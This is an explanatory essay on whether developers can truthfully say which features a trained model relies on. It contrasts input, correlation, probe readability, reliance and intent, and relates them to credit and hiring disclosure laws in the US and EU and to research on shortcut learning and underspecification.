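# Can developers truthfully state which features a learned model uses?

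## What does it mean for a model to use a feature?

A learned model is a computer program whose rule for turning inputs into outputs comes from data, not from a programmer. Lenders run learned models to estimate whether applicants will repay, employers to rank candidates, and hospitals to look for disease on scans. A model's features are the properties of a case that can affect its output, such as an applicant's income, a word in a CV or a patch of an X-ray. Laws on credit, hiring and automated decisions require many firms to say what criteria such a model applies, or why it produced a particular refusal. Firms usually answer with a sentence like "the model uses income and repayment history". But people mean at least five different things by "uses", and the sentence can be true under one meaning and false under another.

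### How a developer trains a model

Most models that score people come from supervised learning. The developer collects past cases and the right answer for each, called the label or target. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, give the example of patients in critical care, where the features include age and existing conditions, and the target is whether the patient died. The aim is a function that predicts well for new patients, whose outcomes nobody knows yet.

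Stein and Raidl (2026), in *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*, describe how developers train a neural network, a layered function whose connections each carry an adjustable number called a weight. The developer first picks an architecture, which is the number of units and how they connect. The architecture fixes a family of possible functions, one for each setting of the weights. The developer also picks a loss function, which measures how far a prediction falls from the label, often as the squared difference between the two. Training starts from some initial weights, computes the average loss over the training cases, adjusts the weights to reduce it, and repeats. The developer then tries the trained network on a test set of cases not used in training. If it predicts those cases well, it usually goes into service; otherwise, the developer changes the settings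 and trains again.

No one writes down how much income should count at any point in this procedure. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write, "We specify how models learn, but not what they learn." *Solving the Black Box Problem* (2019) likewise notes that developers do not typically decide the final values of the weights. Developers can inspect both the training code and the weights. Students in a first course often write their own training code, as *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity* (2024) observes, and anyone who has the finished model can print every weight. But for a large network, no one can look over all those numbers and see what rule they add up to.

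The developer still controls a good deal. A column left out of the data cannot be an input, and a model trained to predict missed payments will differ from one trained to predict profit. But while the developer knows the inputs, the target and the method because it chose them, it has to investigate to find out the rule the model learned.

### Five meanings of "use"

Take the claim "the model uses income".

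| Meaning | The claim is true if | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Input | income is among the data the model receives | the list of inputs |
| Correlation | outputs vary with income across some group of people | the outputs and incomes of that group |
| Readability | someone can recover income from the model's internal numbers | a second, small model trained on those numbers |
| Reliance | changing income, while every other input stays the same, changes the output | running the model on both versions |
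| Intent | the developer meant the model to judge income | the design documents |

These often go together, which is why ordinary speech gets by with one word. They also come apart in quite ordinary models.

A model's input may have no effect on its predictions. *Machine learning-enhanced modeling approach for optimally predicting household level food insecurity*, a study of Ethiopian households during the pandemic, describes linear models that had 23 variables available. Ridge regression, a fitting method that shrinks weights, kept all 23. The lasso, a related method that can shrink a weight to exactly zero, kept 16. "The model uses 23 variables" would correctly describe the inputs to the lasso model, but changing a household's answers for the seven dropped variables could not change the prediction.

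An output can also correlate with a feature that the model never receives. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) trained a linear model on health-survey records of 25,535 people to predict death within five years. The inputs were age, income ratio, blood pressure and waist circumference. Body mass index was not an input, so changing it could not alter a prediction. But because it correlates with the inputs, one standard method of dividing credit among features gave it some of the credit. Chen and colleagues consider this useful because it can help expose a model that tracks a sensitive trait through other inputs after the developer has removed the trait itself.

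Conversely, a model can give weight to a feature that has no statistical connection with the target. Haufe and colleagues consider data in which x1 = y − x2, where y is the target and x2 is unrelated to it. The best linear model is f = x1 + x2, which recovers y exactly. If y is 10, for example, x1 is 7 when x2 is 3 and 5 when x2 is 5, and the model returns 10 both times. The output is statistically independent of x2, although x2 carries as much weight as x1. In their medical example, a disease is associated with blood pressure but not with age. Normal blood pressure rises with age, so a good model needs the patient's age to subtract the age-related part.

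Haufe and colleagues conclude that such examples put the notion of "using a feature" in doubt. A narrower conclusion seems enough, which is that developers have to say which kind of change they mean. If a clerk mistypes x2 as 5 and leaves x1 at 7, the model returns 12, so its output depends on the number entered for x2. If x2 really changes, x1 changes with it and the output stays the same. A developer who tells patients that age affects the score is therefore right if this means changing the age on the form, but wrong if it means growing older.

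Readability concerns a neural network's activations, the numbers it computes between input and output. Researchers train a small model, a probe, to predict some property from them. In *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*, Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023) use coloured shapes to show that a probe can predict a property even when the model's output doesn't depend on it. Suppose the network's last internal layer holds two numbers, a and b, where a + b indicates colour and a − b indicates shape. A model that outputs colour adds them. A probe that subtracts them gets the shape right every time, though shape doesn't affect the colour output. Earlier work had recovered patients' race from the internal layers of disease-detection models, and Glocker and colleagues argue that such a result is necessary but not sufficient for showing that the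 diagnosis draws on race. It is still a reason for suspicion, since *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* found age, race and sex recoverable across several kinds of medical image and links this to fairness gaps between groups.

Experiments that alter a model's activations support the distinction between what can be read from a model and what the model uses. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, trained an image model to count black shapes and then copied activations from one image's run into another's. In the final layers, a probe on the patches that contained objects recovered the count with over 90% accuracy, but swapping those activations did not change the answer. In the middle layers, the probe did much worse, but the swap could change an answer from 1 to 2. A probe's failure at one place in a network is therefore weak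 evidence that the model doesn't use the feature. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, studied a language model that answered "True" or "False" to factual statements. They removed components that a truth probe weighted heavily but to which the model's answer was not especially sensitive. About 6% of answers flipped, compared with 1% for random components and 13 to 27% for components that ranked high on both measures. This is one model on one narrow task, but it shows that being able to read a feature from a model is some evidence that the model relies on it, though not enough to establish that it does.

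Of the meanings of "use", intent is the closest to what a developer knows first-hand, but intending a model to use a feature does not guarantee that the model uses it in any other sense. Haufe and colleagues cite image data in which a watermark happened to correlate with the label. A model can score well on such data by relying on the watermark, and its developer can still sincerely say that the purpose was to recognise what the picture shows.

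### Three models that agree until they do not

A small example shows how far a developer can be from knowing the criterion. A lender trains on two features: x1, the income an applicant states, and x2, the income the lender verifies, both in thousands a year. In the training file the two are equal for every applicant, because the lender had kept only records where they matched. Consider three models that score an applicant by:

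- f = x1
- f = x2
- f = (x1 + x2)/2

The three models give identical scores on the training file, so they have identical loss, and a test set drawn from the same file can't distinguish them either. Suppose someone then applies with a stated income of 60 and a verified income of 40. The model that scores stated income gives 60, the model that scores verified income gives 40, and the model that scores the average gives 50. If the lender approves applicants who score 45 or above, this person is refused only under the model that scores verified income.

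Suppose each developer has published the sentence "our model assesses verified income". The sentence is true of all three models if it means that verified income is an input. It is also true of all three if it means that scores correlate with verified income, because every score matches verified income perfectly on the training file. It may well be true of what all three developers intended. If it means that the model relies on verified income, it is false of f = x1, true of f = x2, and incomplete for the average, which also relies on x1. "Our model assesses income" would be true of all three, but it omits which income the model uses, and that decides this applicant's case.

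Each developer could find the right answer by reading formulas this short. For a large network, the developer would have to invent an applicant whose two incomes differ and run the model on variants of that case. Nothing in the training results would prompt anyone to try this, and a real model may have thousands of features with overlaps nobody has listed.

A technical choice that has nothing to do with lending often determines which of the three a developer gets. Ridge regression adds a penalty on the squares of the weights. Putting a weight of 1 on a single feature gives a penalty of 1, while putting ½ on each of two gives ¼ + ¼ = ½, so ridge favours the average. The lasso penalises the absolute size of the weights, so both options have the same penalty and the split depends on the details of the algorithm. *Ridge and Lasso*, a software guide, shows this with a predictor entered twice.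 Ridge gave both copies a weight of 0.345, while the lasso gave them 0.819 and 0.051. When features are highly correlated but not identical, the lasso usually selects an "arbitrary" one, according to *Introduction to Machine Learning*, a set of course slides from LMU Munich. A lender's model may therefore average the two incomes because it was fitted with ridge, without any finding that both figures matter to repayment.

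One could fairly object that asking which column the model "really" uses is pointless if x1 and x2 can never differ. If one column is a copy of the other, for example, an applicant with 60 and 40 is impossible. Chen and colleagues report the same objection to explanation methods that change one feature at a time and so evaluate the model on data points that could not occur. The question matters in practice only where features can differ once the model is in service, as stated and verified income clearly can.

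### The whole model and the single decision

The statement "the model relies on income" describes a model, and it neither implies nor follows from "we refused you because of your income", which describes one decision.

The standard measure for a whole model is model reliance. *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (2018) defines it as the model's expected loss after someone scrambles a feature, so that it carries no information, divided by the model's ordinary loss. If a model's loss rises from 0.10 to 0.15 when someone shuffles incomes among applicants, its reliance on income is 1.5. A value of 1 means that scrambling the feature leaves the average loss unchanged, though individual outputs may still change, since higher losses for some applicants can balance lower losses for others. The strict claim that a model never relies on a feature is much stronger. It requires that changing that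 feature alone never changes the output, whatever the other inputs are, so a single applicant whose output changes is enough to refute it.

For a single decision, it also matters whether the output in question is the score or the approval. Under the averaging model, the applicant with 60 and 40 scores 50. Any change in the verified income figure of 40 would change the score, but the lender would still approve the applicant unless that figure dropped below 30. At 35, for example, the score would be 47.5 and the applicant would still be approved.

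### Faithful and plausible explanations

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) separate two qualities that researchers had often conflated. An explanation is plausible if people find it convincing, and faithful if it accurately reflects the process that produced the output. "Verified income was too low" is a highly plausible reason for a lender to give, but it is unfaithful if the model is f = x1. Jacovi and Goldberg worry about a judge who receives a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a reason that the judge takes to be the model's own. A convincing but false reason may be the worst outcome in this case, because it gives the judge no cause to look further.

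They also argue that neither human approval of an explanation nor its usefulness can test whether it is faithful. They imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when its answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust answers with sensible-looking highlights and would make better decisions, even though the highlights don't show how the system reached any answer.

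They think perfect faithfulness is probably out of reach, because an explanation simplifies the model and so must differ from it for some inputs. They propose treating faithfulness as a matter of degree, which may be high for one task or group of similar cases and low for others. That is sensible, but an explanation can only be accurate to some degree if it makes a definite claim. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) points out that explanations often don't specify what they claim. Naming a feature as the reason for an output may mean that the output depends on the feature, or that the feature is enough by itself to support the output.

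Their credit examples show how these two readings differ. In the first, a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit together raise an applicant's risk score by 4 points, but neither adds anything alone. The penalty depends on the short history, since correcting it would remove all 4 points, but the short history is not enough to trigger the penalty. In the second, either factor is enough, and the applicant has both. Correcting the short history then changes nothing, because the heavy credit use keeps the penalty in place. The applicant could receive a notice citing "short credit history" in both cases, but correcting it would help only in the first.

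## What do disclosure rules require firms to say?

A lender writes "short credit history" on a refusal notice because the law requires it to give reasons. Several laws in the United States and the European Union impose similar duties. Some require a firm to describe its model to everyone it is about to assess, and others require it to explain a decision afterwards to the person affected. The newest, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, takes effect on 1 January 2027. It also requires a model's developer to inform the deployer, the firm that uses the model to make decisions about people.

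These laws contain the terms "uses", "affect" or "considered" but do not define them. A firm therefore has to work out from context whether it must list the data its model receives or find out which features change the output.

| Rule | Who tells whom | When | Closest meaning of "use" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois video interview act | employer tells applicant | before the interview | input or reliance |
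| New York City Local Law 144 | employer or employment agency tells candidate | at least 10 business days before using the tool | intent or reliance |
| California automated-decision rules | business tells consumer | when it collects the data, and again on request | reliance, by category of data |
| US Regulation B | creditor tells applicant | usually within 30 days of a complete application | reliance in one decision |
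| EU data protection law, Article 15 | the organisation responsible for the data tells the person | on request | reliance in one decision |
| EU AI Act, Article 13 | provider tells deployer | with the system | none specified |
| EU AI Act, Article 86 | deployer tells affected person | on request, after the decision | none specified |
| Colorado SB 26-189 | developer tells deployer, deployer tells consumer | before use, and within 30 days of an adverse outcome | input in the act, reliance in the August 2026 draft rules |

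### Notices before a decision

The Illinois Artificial Intelligence Video Interview Act, in force since 2020, covers employers who use AI to analyse video interviews they ask applicants to record for jobs based in Illinois. Before the interview, the employer must tell the applicant about the AI, explain how it works and "what general types of characteristics it uses to evaluate applicants", and get their consent.

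A requirement to disclose "general types" is easy to meet. An employer could write that the system evaluates word choice and tone of voice. The vendor can confirm this as a description of inputs, because it knows whether the software receives sound. But the applicant consents only to the evaluation the employer described. If the model also gives higher scores to people who sit in front of a bookshelf, the applicant has not agreed to that, even though the video was an input. The consent requirement makes little sense unless "uses" means something close to "relies on." The act does not require the vendor to help the employer find out what the model relies on.

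New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, is more specific. An employer or employment agency must tell candidates who live in the city which "job qualifications and characteristics" an automated employment decision tool "will use" to assess them. A separate clause entitles candidates to ask what type of data the tool collects and where it comes from. That clause would add little if "characteristics" meant only inputs, so the better reading is that the employer must say what the tool evaluates.

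Employers can easily meet this duty with a statement of intent. For example, "The tool assesses communication skills" describes what someone bought the tool to do. That description may be inaccurate, because the city's rules apply the law only to tools for which a computer "at least in part identifies the inputs" and how much each one counts. Employers must therefore state criteria that no person fully chose. The statement is also a prediction, because the employer must make it ten business days before using the tool on the candidate.

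Many employers fall outside the New York law. Under the city's rules, the law applies only if the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or lets it override other conclusions. An employer who gives a score and an interview equal weight does not have to give notice.

California's rules come closest to the language of cause and effect. From 1 January 2027, businesses must give people a notice when or before they collect their data, according to *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026). The notice must state which categories of personal information affect the output, the type of output, whether the output is the only factor in the decision, and what any human reviewer does. A category that goes into the model but never changes the result does not "affect the output", so a business that lists every input may be overstating which categories do.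 The seven variables that the lasso dropped in the Ethiopian food-insecurity study would be examples of inputs that don't affect the output.

Categories are coarse, though. "Financial information" would be accurate both for a model that scores stated income and for one that scores verified income, so an applicant whose two figures differ would not learn which one the model used. Consumers may use the notice to decide whether to opt out of the automated process, where the rules allow it, and a vague category gives them less information for that decision.

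After a decision, a consumer in California can ask for more. According to Zweifel-Keegan, the business must explain how the system processed the person's information to generate the output, including "the parameters and the specific output itself". In machine learning, "parameters" normally means the weights, but a list of weights would not help a refused tenant understand the decision. The sensible reading is that the business must say which of the person's details produced the result, which again means saying what the system relied on.

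The California rules apply only to businesses above certain thresholds of size or data use, and only where the system substantially replaces human decision-making. According to Bloomberg Government's *California's ADMT Regulations Reshape the AI Business Landscape*, commenters complained during the rulemaking that the proposed definition could cover spreadsheets and calculators, and the regulator narrowed it. The rules do not apply if a person who understands the output reviews it along with other relevant information and has the authority to change the decision.

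### Reasons after a refusal

US lenders had to give reasons for refusing credit long before they used machine learning. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, gives a creditor 30 days from receiving a complete application to notify the applicant of its decision. If it refuses, it must either state the reasons or tell the applicant how to ask for them. The reasons must be specific and the principal ones. The regulation's official commentary adds that they must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored".

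That wording suits a scorecard, a printed table that awards, say, 12 points for five years at the same address. Every factor on a scorecard is an input that changes the total, so the different meanings of "use" rarely give different answers. With a neural network, the creditor can say that the model "considered" all 400 inputs because they all went in. The word "actually" suggests a narrower meaning, as does the rest of the commentary. A creditor must disclose every principal reason and name the real factor, such as the age of a car, even if the applicant can't see what it has to do with repaying a loan. In Jacovi and Goldberg's terms, the reason must be faithful but need not be plausible.

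The regulation otherwise requires little. A creditor need not say how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so it can write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence". According to the commentary, listing more than four reasons is unlikely to help anyone. The methods it describes for choosing which factors to list work best for simple points systems. But the regulation expressly bars a creditor from saying only that the applicant's score was too low.

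Suppose a lender's model scores only the income that applicants state, and the lender refuses anyone below 45,000. An applicant who earns 60,000 mistypes it as 40,000, and the lender's own check confirms the correct figure. The lender ticks "income insufficient for amount of credit requested" on the bureau's sample form. The model did score income, but the applicant won't know what went wrong, whereas "stated income" would have pointed to the typing error. It is debatable whether the sample wording is specific enough in such a case, and the answer depends on the lender knowing which of the two figures its model uses.

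The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal agency that writes Regulation B, addressed complex models in two circulars. In 2022 it took the position that a creditor may not use a model so complex that the creditor can't give specific and accurate reasons. In 2023 it added that a creditor may not tick the nearest item on the sample form if that item doesn't reflect the actual reason. The bureau withdrew 67 guidance documents in May 2025, and a creditor should check whether either circular is among them before citing it as current. The duty doesn't depend on the circulars, which interpret the law for enforcers. The regulation itself requires specific principal reasons, and its commentary requires that they be accurate.

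In November 2025 the bureau also proposed two sets of amendments to the regulation, as the law firm Wiley reported in *Consumer Protection Download* (2025). They dealt mainly with discrimination claims based on a policy's effects, lending programmes for disadvantaged groups, and data on small-business loans. Neither set was aimed at the statement of reasons.

In the EU, the right to an explanation comes mainly from a privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation. Article 15 entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions about them. The EU Court of Justice interpreted this phrase on 27 February 2025, in case C-203/22. In that case, a mobile phone company in Austria had refused a €10-a-month contract to a person identified as CK, after an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. CK wanted to know how the assessment had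 worked.

The Court held that CK was entitled to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the personal data to reach the result. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step in the calculation would be enough, because most people could not understand them. The Court suggested that a firm might instead tell the person how far different data would have led to a different result.

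This suggestion describes a counterfactual test, which fits what a firm can check better than any other rule here. If a firm tells an applicant that an income 5,000 higher would have changed the outcome, it can check by running the model with that income. It still has to report awkward answers truthfully, for example that a longer credit history would have changed nothing because heavy use of credit was enough for a refusal.

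The profile that the company described also differed from the one it applied. The Austrian court that referred the case had noted that the information CK received pointed to good creditworthiness, although the assessment had led to a refusal over €10 a month. The Court's standard concerns what the firm "actually applied", so even a clear account of some other profile can't satisfy it. The person who receives such an account may have no way to notice the problem unless the account contradicts the outcome, as it did in CK's case.

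The judgment also placed the duty to disclose on the company that produced the credit assessment, since that company was responsible for processing the data. In the United States, the lender or employer must make the disclosure to the applicant, even when another company built the model.

The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, divides the duty to explain between the firm that provides an AI system and the firm that deploys it. Article 13 requires the provider of a high-risk system to design it so that deployers can interpret its output. High-risk systems include most tools for hiring and for scoring creditworthiness. The provider's instructions must cover, "where applicable", the system's ability to supply information relevant to explaining its output. Article 86 lets a person seriously affected by a decision ask the deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role and of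 "the main elements of the decision taken".

Neither article requires anyone to list the features the model relies on. "Main elements of the decision" could mean the main features behind the score, or the fact that the bank combined a score with an officer's judgement and gave the score more weight. A bank can report the second without knowing how the model works internally.

The Act as adopted set 2 August 2026 as the starting date for Articles 13 and 86. In November 2025 the European Commission's Digital Omnibus proposed postponing the main duties for high-risk systems. For uses such as hiring and credit, Article 13 would then apply from 2 December 2027 at the latest. The proposal did not change the date for Article 86, so a deployer could owe people explanations more than a year before the provider had to give it the means to produce them. However, the proposal also postponed the rules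 that define a high-risk system, so a deployer could argue that Article 86 had nothing to apply to in the meantime.

### Colorado's act and its rules

Colorado passed a broad law on algorithmic discrimination in 2024, but it never took effect. Senate Bill 26-189 replaced it in May 2026 with a narrower law about notices, corrections and human review. The new law covers decisions on education, jobs, housing, lending, insurance, health care and essential public services. According to the Future of Privacy Forum (2026), a think tank, whether the law applies to a system depends on whether the system processes personal data, how independently of people it works, how much its output contributes to the final decision, and how serious the decision is.

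The output must "materially influence" the decision, meaning it is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome. *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (Staney, 2026) reports that the attorney general's adopted rules presume material influence whenever a tool scores, ranks or recommends a person and the deployer looks at the result before or while deciding. In one of the rules' examples, a hiring manager studies work samples, interviews every candidate and also sees an AI score. The presumption applies, but the manager can probably rebut it with evidence of an independent review.

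This question is about how people used the model's output, and an employer can answer it by watching its own staff. It is much harder to find out how the model used the candidate's details. The act itself mostly requires disclosure of how people used the output. Within 30 days of an adverse outcome, such as a refusal or much worse terms, the deployer must describe the decision and "the role the covered ADMT played" in it (ADMT stands for automated decision-making technology). It must also tell the person how to obtain the system's name, version and developer, and the "types, categories, and sources of personal data used". This list does not include the word "reason". The data it covers are inputs, which a deployer with decent records can list correctly.

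The Colorado Department of Law's draft *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* of August 2026 introduced a requirement that deployers state the principal reasons for an outcome specifically and accurately. Under the draft, "internal standards or policies" was too vague, while "credit score and length of employment" was specific enough. "Health condition information" was also acceptable, though it is broad.

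The draft went further than Regulation B on inferences. If a principal reason was something the system had inferred, the deployer had to name the inference and the data behind it. The drafters' example was a job applicant rejected for "socioeconomic status", which the system had inferred from employment history and location. The requirement works well if the software has a separate component that labels people by status, but a single network that goes straight from a CV to a score has no such label. Someone might recover status from the network's activations with a probe, but as Glocker and colleagues showed, that would not establish that the score depends on it. A deployer could comply by reporting only the inferences its software displays and omitting those that nobody designed.

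A deployer could also cite a score, as in another example where it attributes a tenant's double deposit to a risk score of 82 out of 100, "based on" rental history and credit score. That statement is easy to make truthfully if "based on" refers to inputs. In a credit decision under Regulation B, a creditor could not give such a risk score as a reason and would be expected to identify the factors that raised it.

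Under the draft's most demanding clause, a deployer failed to comply if it was "not able to accurately explain the principal reason(s)" why the system had influenced an adverse decision. A separate clause already required the stated reasons to be accurate, but a deployer could meet that requirement by guessing correctly. If it wrote "length of employment" because that seemed likely, and the model had relied on it, the notice would be accurate even though the deployer could not have explained the decision. The draft made being unable to explain the decision a violation in itself, much as the federal circular of 2022 had done for credit.

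Other parts of the draft weakened this demand. A deployer that already sent a notice under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, the federal law on background and credit reports, could add a few items to it instead of sending the full Colorado disclosure, and those items did not include the principal reasons. In one example, an employer rejected 77 of 87 applicants using a tool that drew on such reports. The standard federal notice states that the reporting agency did not make the decision and can't give the reasons, and it doesn't require the employer to give them either, so all 77 could have received a compliant notice without reasons. Lenders had a similar option, but Regulation B would still have required them to give reasons.

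The attorney general circulated a second draft in October and adopted the rules on 19 November. The August draft gave deployers ten business days to answer a mailed or emailed request for more information and required online answers immediately. Staney reports a deadline of 15 days in the adopted version. The adopted rules also expressly cover loan servicing and debt collection, which the August definition of financial services did not mention, according to PYMNTS's *Colorado's AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026).

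Neither account mentions the clause on firms that can't explain their reasons, so we can't tell from them whether it survived. There is a small hint that people still thought the October draft too weak on this point. In Contestability's *Making review rights usable*, a comment filed on 24 October, the graduate student Kerry Thornhill proposed that deployers give reasons specific to each decision, so that people could identify and challenge the grounds. But commenters often ask for more than a draft contains, so the clause may have been there all along. Until a deployer has checked the adopted text, it should treat the August clause as evidence of what the attorney general wanted, not as law.

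Even without the clause, the act means that deployers need some knowledge of the factors behind a model's output. A person who suffers an adverse outcome can ask for human review, "to the extent commercially reasonable". The reviewer must have enough information to understand "the principal factors used to generate the output". A deployer that doesn't know those factors can't give them to the reviewer, so its review can't meet the definition. Because the legislature created this duty, no change to the rules could remove it.

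Enforcement is on hold. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued over the 2024 law in April 2026. According to Tech Jack Solutions, the attorney general agreed to suspend enforcement on 27 April, before the replacement law existed. In October, Mills (2026) reported in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* that the suspension and the case were both continuing. On 3 December, Staney wrote that a court order blocks enforcement until two weeks after the judge rules, and that the adopted rules were not yet final. The starting date of 1 January 2027 still stands. The attorney general's department wrote in a letter that enforcement, once it begins, will focus on "egregious and intentional violations". In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) criticises the letter as not binding.

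### What the developer must pass on

An employer that buys a ranking tool usually sees only the candidates' files that go in and the scores that come out, so it depends on the developer if it has to explain a score. Regulation B and the two hiring laws leave this arrangement to contracts between the firms, while Colorado's act regulates it directly.

The developer must give each deployer:

- a statement of the system's intended uses and known harmful uses
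- the categories of data used to train it, "to the extent known"
- its known limitations and risks
- instructions for use, monitoring and human review
- any other information the deployer reasonably needs for its own notices

The list does not include the criteria the model applies. A deployer learns only what data the model could have learned from and what uses the developer intended. Because some items cover only what is "known," a developer who never investigated has less to disclose than one who tested the model and found a problem.

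The last item could fill the gap, since a deployer that must give principal reasons reasonably needs to know them. The August draft was more explicit, stating that a developer "should" include instructions, "as appropriate", for determining the "reasoning and primary factors" behind an individual output. The same draft made it a violation for a deployer to be unable to explain the reasons. The deployer therefore had an unqualified duty to give the correct reasons without access to the weights, while the developer, which had access, had only a qualified duty to provide a method for finding them.

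The act excuses a deployer that lacks information from its developer, but only for the system's name, version and developer, and the types and sources of data. The excuse does not cover the description of the system's role, where the August draft placed the principal reasons, so a deployer could not omit those reasons because the developer had refused to provide them.

A developer may withhold trade secrets but must notify the deployer that it has done so. The August draft also required the developer to cite its legal authority and find a way to provide sufficient information without revealing the secret. That seems workable for explaining the reasons behind a decision, because an employer can tell a candidate that a gap in employment lowered the score without publishing the formula.

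Many products involve more than two firms. For example, a software company may build a CV-screening product on another company's large language model and sell it to employers. The August draft required the software company to obtain the documentation for any covered component and pass it on. But the act excludes general-purpose conversational systems if nobody markets or configures them for covered decisions and their usage policy forbids that use. It also exempts the maker of a component that someone else has built into a covered system without the maker's actual knowledge. The software company may then have no documentation to request, even though the language model does most of the evaluating, and would have to test the combined product itself.

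The act requires developers to notify deployers of material updates to a model "within a reasonable time". These expressly include changes to the model's parameters that are likely to affect its outputs in a relevant way. Retraining can alter which features a model relies on without altering its inputs, purpose or overall accuracy. Suppose a vendor retrains its ranking tool on 1 March and tells employers on 20 March. A rejection letter sent on 10 March might give reasons that applied only to the February version, although the retrained version rejected the candidate.

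Both firms must keep records for three years, and the act mentions version identifiers and changelogs. These would show which version made a given decision. But checking the reasons in the letter would mean rerunning that version on the candidate's file with one detail changed, and the act does not expressly require either firm to keep a working copy.

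## Why do trained models rely on features nobody chose?

Any feature that predicts the label helps reduce a model's error on the training data, whether or not it has anything to do with the task, so retraining can change which features the model relies on. A feature that predicts the label there but is not what the task is about is called a shortcut.

Most photographs of cows, for example, show them on grass, so a network can often get the label right by detecting grass. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) describes networks that fail to recognise a cow on a beach, and one that may label an empty green hillside a "herd of grazing sheep".

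### The easiest feature tends to win

Geirhos and colleagues designed a small task in which they knew every available rule. They trained a three-layer network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. The stars always appeared in the top right or bottom left corner, and the moons in the other two. The network classified new pictures well when they followed the same arrangement. When location no longer predicted the shape, it did no better than guessing, because it had learned to classify by location.

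At least three features separate the moons from the stars in the training pictures: the object's shape, its location, and the number of white pixels, since the moons are smaller. Most people would use shape, but nothing in the pictures makes it a better choice than the other two.

The usual test could not have revealed this, because developers normally make a test set by setting aside a random part of the data they collected. Any regularity in the training cases, including the corners, therefore also holds in the test cases. A high test score shows that the model has not merely memorised its training cases. As with the lender's two income figures, developers can tell the rules apart only by using cases in which the features disagree, and someone has to suspect that location matters before making such pictures.

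When several rules fit the training data, the one a network learns depends partly on which is easiest to learn. To see one way this can happen, suppose a developer labels sick patients +1 and healthy patients −1, and two features predict the label perfectly. The first, x1, is a stamp that the scanner prints on the image, with a value of +3 for sick patients and −3 for healthy ones. The second, x2, is a faint shadow on the lung, with a value of +1 for sick patients and −1 for healthy ones. The model's score is w1x1 + w2x2, and both weights start at zero.

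Each training step changes a weight in proportion to the remaining error times the size of its feature, so the stamp's weight grows three times as fast as the shadow's. The error reaches zero when 3w1 + w2 = 1, which gives w1 = 0.3 and w2 = 0.1. For a sick patient, the stamp contributes 0.9 to the score and the shadow 0.1. The shadow alone could have brought the error to zero, but once the error is gone, nothing increases the shadow's weight. If a sick patient later visits a clinic whose scanner prints the other stamp, the score is −0.9 + 0.1 = −0.8, and the model classifies the patient as healthy.

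The model relies on the stamp here only because the stamp's numbers are larger. A neural network can also rely on a feature because a simpler function is enough to extract it. Researchers call this simplicity bias, and *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020) tested how strong it can be. Its datasets contained several features that each predicted the label perfectly, one of them simpler than the rest. After training, the researchers scrambled some of the features and measured the AUC, which is the chance that a model scores a random positive case above a random negative one. An AUC of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing. In several types of network, scrambling all the complex features left the AUC at 1.00, while scrambling only the simplest one lowered it to about 0.5. The networks did not use features that would have worked just as well, so a developer who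 listed every predictive feature as a criterion would have been wrong about all but one.

These datasets were partly artificial, because researchers need to know in advance which feature is the simple one. *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (Morwani, Batra and colleagues, 2023) addressed this by defining the bias rigorously, but only for networks with one hidden layer. In ordinary data, several features rarely predict the label equally well, so a model benefits more from combining them, and the result from these datasets is best read as an extreme case.

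### Equal scores, different features

Ease of learning doesn't fully determine which shortcut a model learns. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) found that a developer can't expect the same shortcut each time it trains a model. They call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many different models that predict equally well on held-out data. The procedure selects only for predictive performance, so which of these models it returns is arbitrary.

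Underspecification differs from a problem in the data itself. One network for diagnosing skin lesions relied heavily on surgical ink, because doctors had marked the lesions they thought cancerous. Their judgements may have drawn on information outside the image, so any model that made the best possible predictions on that data would have had to use the ink. Training the network again on the same data would produce the same fault. With underspecification, the data may allow a good model, but training may or may not produce it.

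D'Amour and colleagues tested how common this is using training procedures of the kind companies deploy for photographs, medical images, text and health records. They repeated the training, changing only details that don't affect the ordinary test score, such as the random seed, which sets the chance elements of training, including the initial weights. Then they ran stress tests, which check a model on inputs designed to probe one aspect of its behaviour. In every application, models with equivalent ordinary scores behaved differently in the stress tests. Changing only the seed could produce models that used different shortcuts.

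A Rashomon set is a set of models that are almost equally accurate, named after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. To define one, a developer chooses a family of models and a tolerance ε. The set contains every model in the family whose average loss is within ε of the family's lowest.

In the lender's training file, stated income x1 always equals verified income x2, so every model of the form f = w·x1 + (1 − w)·x2, with w between 0 and 1, gives the same scores on that file. All of these models therefore belong to the same set of models that are equally accurate on the training file. The model relies only on verified income at w = 0 and only on stated income at w = 1. *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, which supplied the measure of model reliance, proposes reporting the lowest and highest reliance on a feature across such a set. For verified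 income, that range runs from no reliance to complete reliance.

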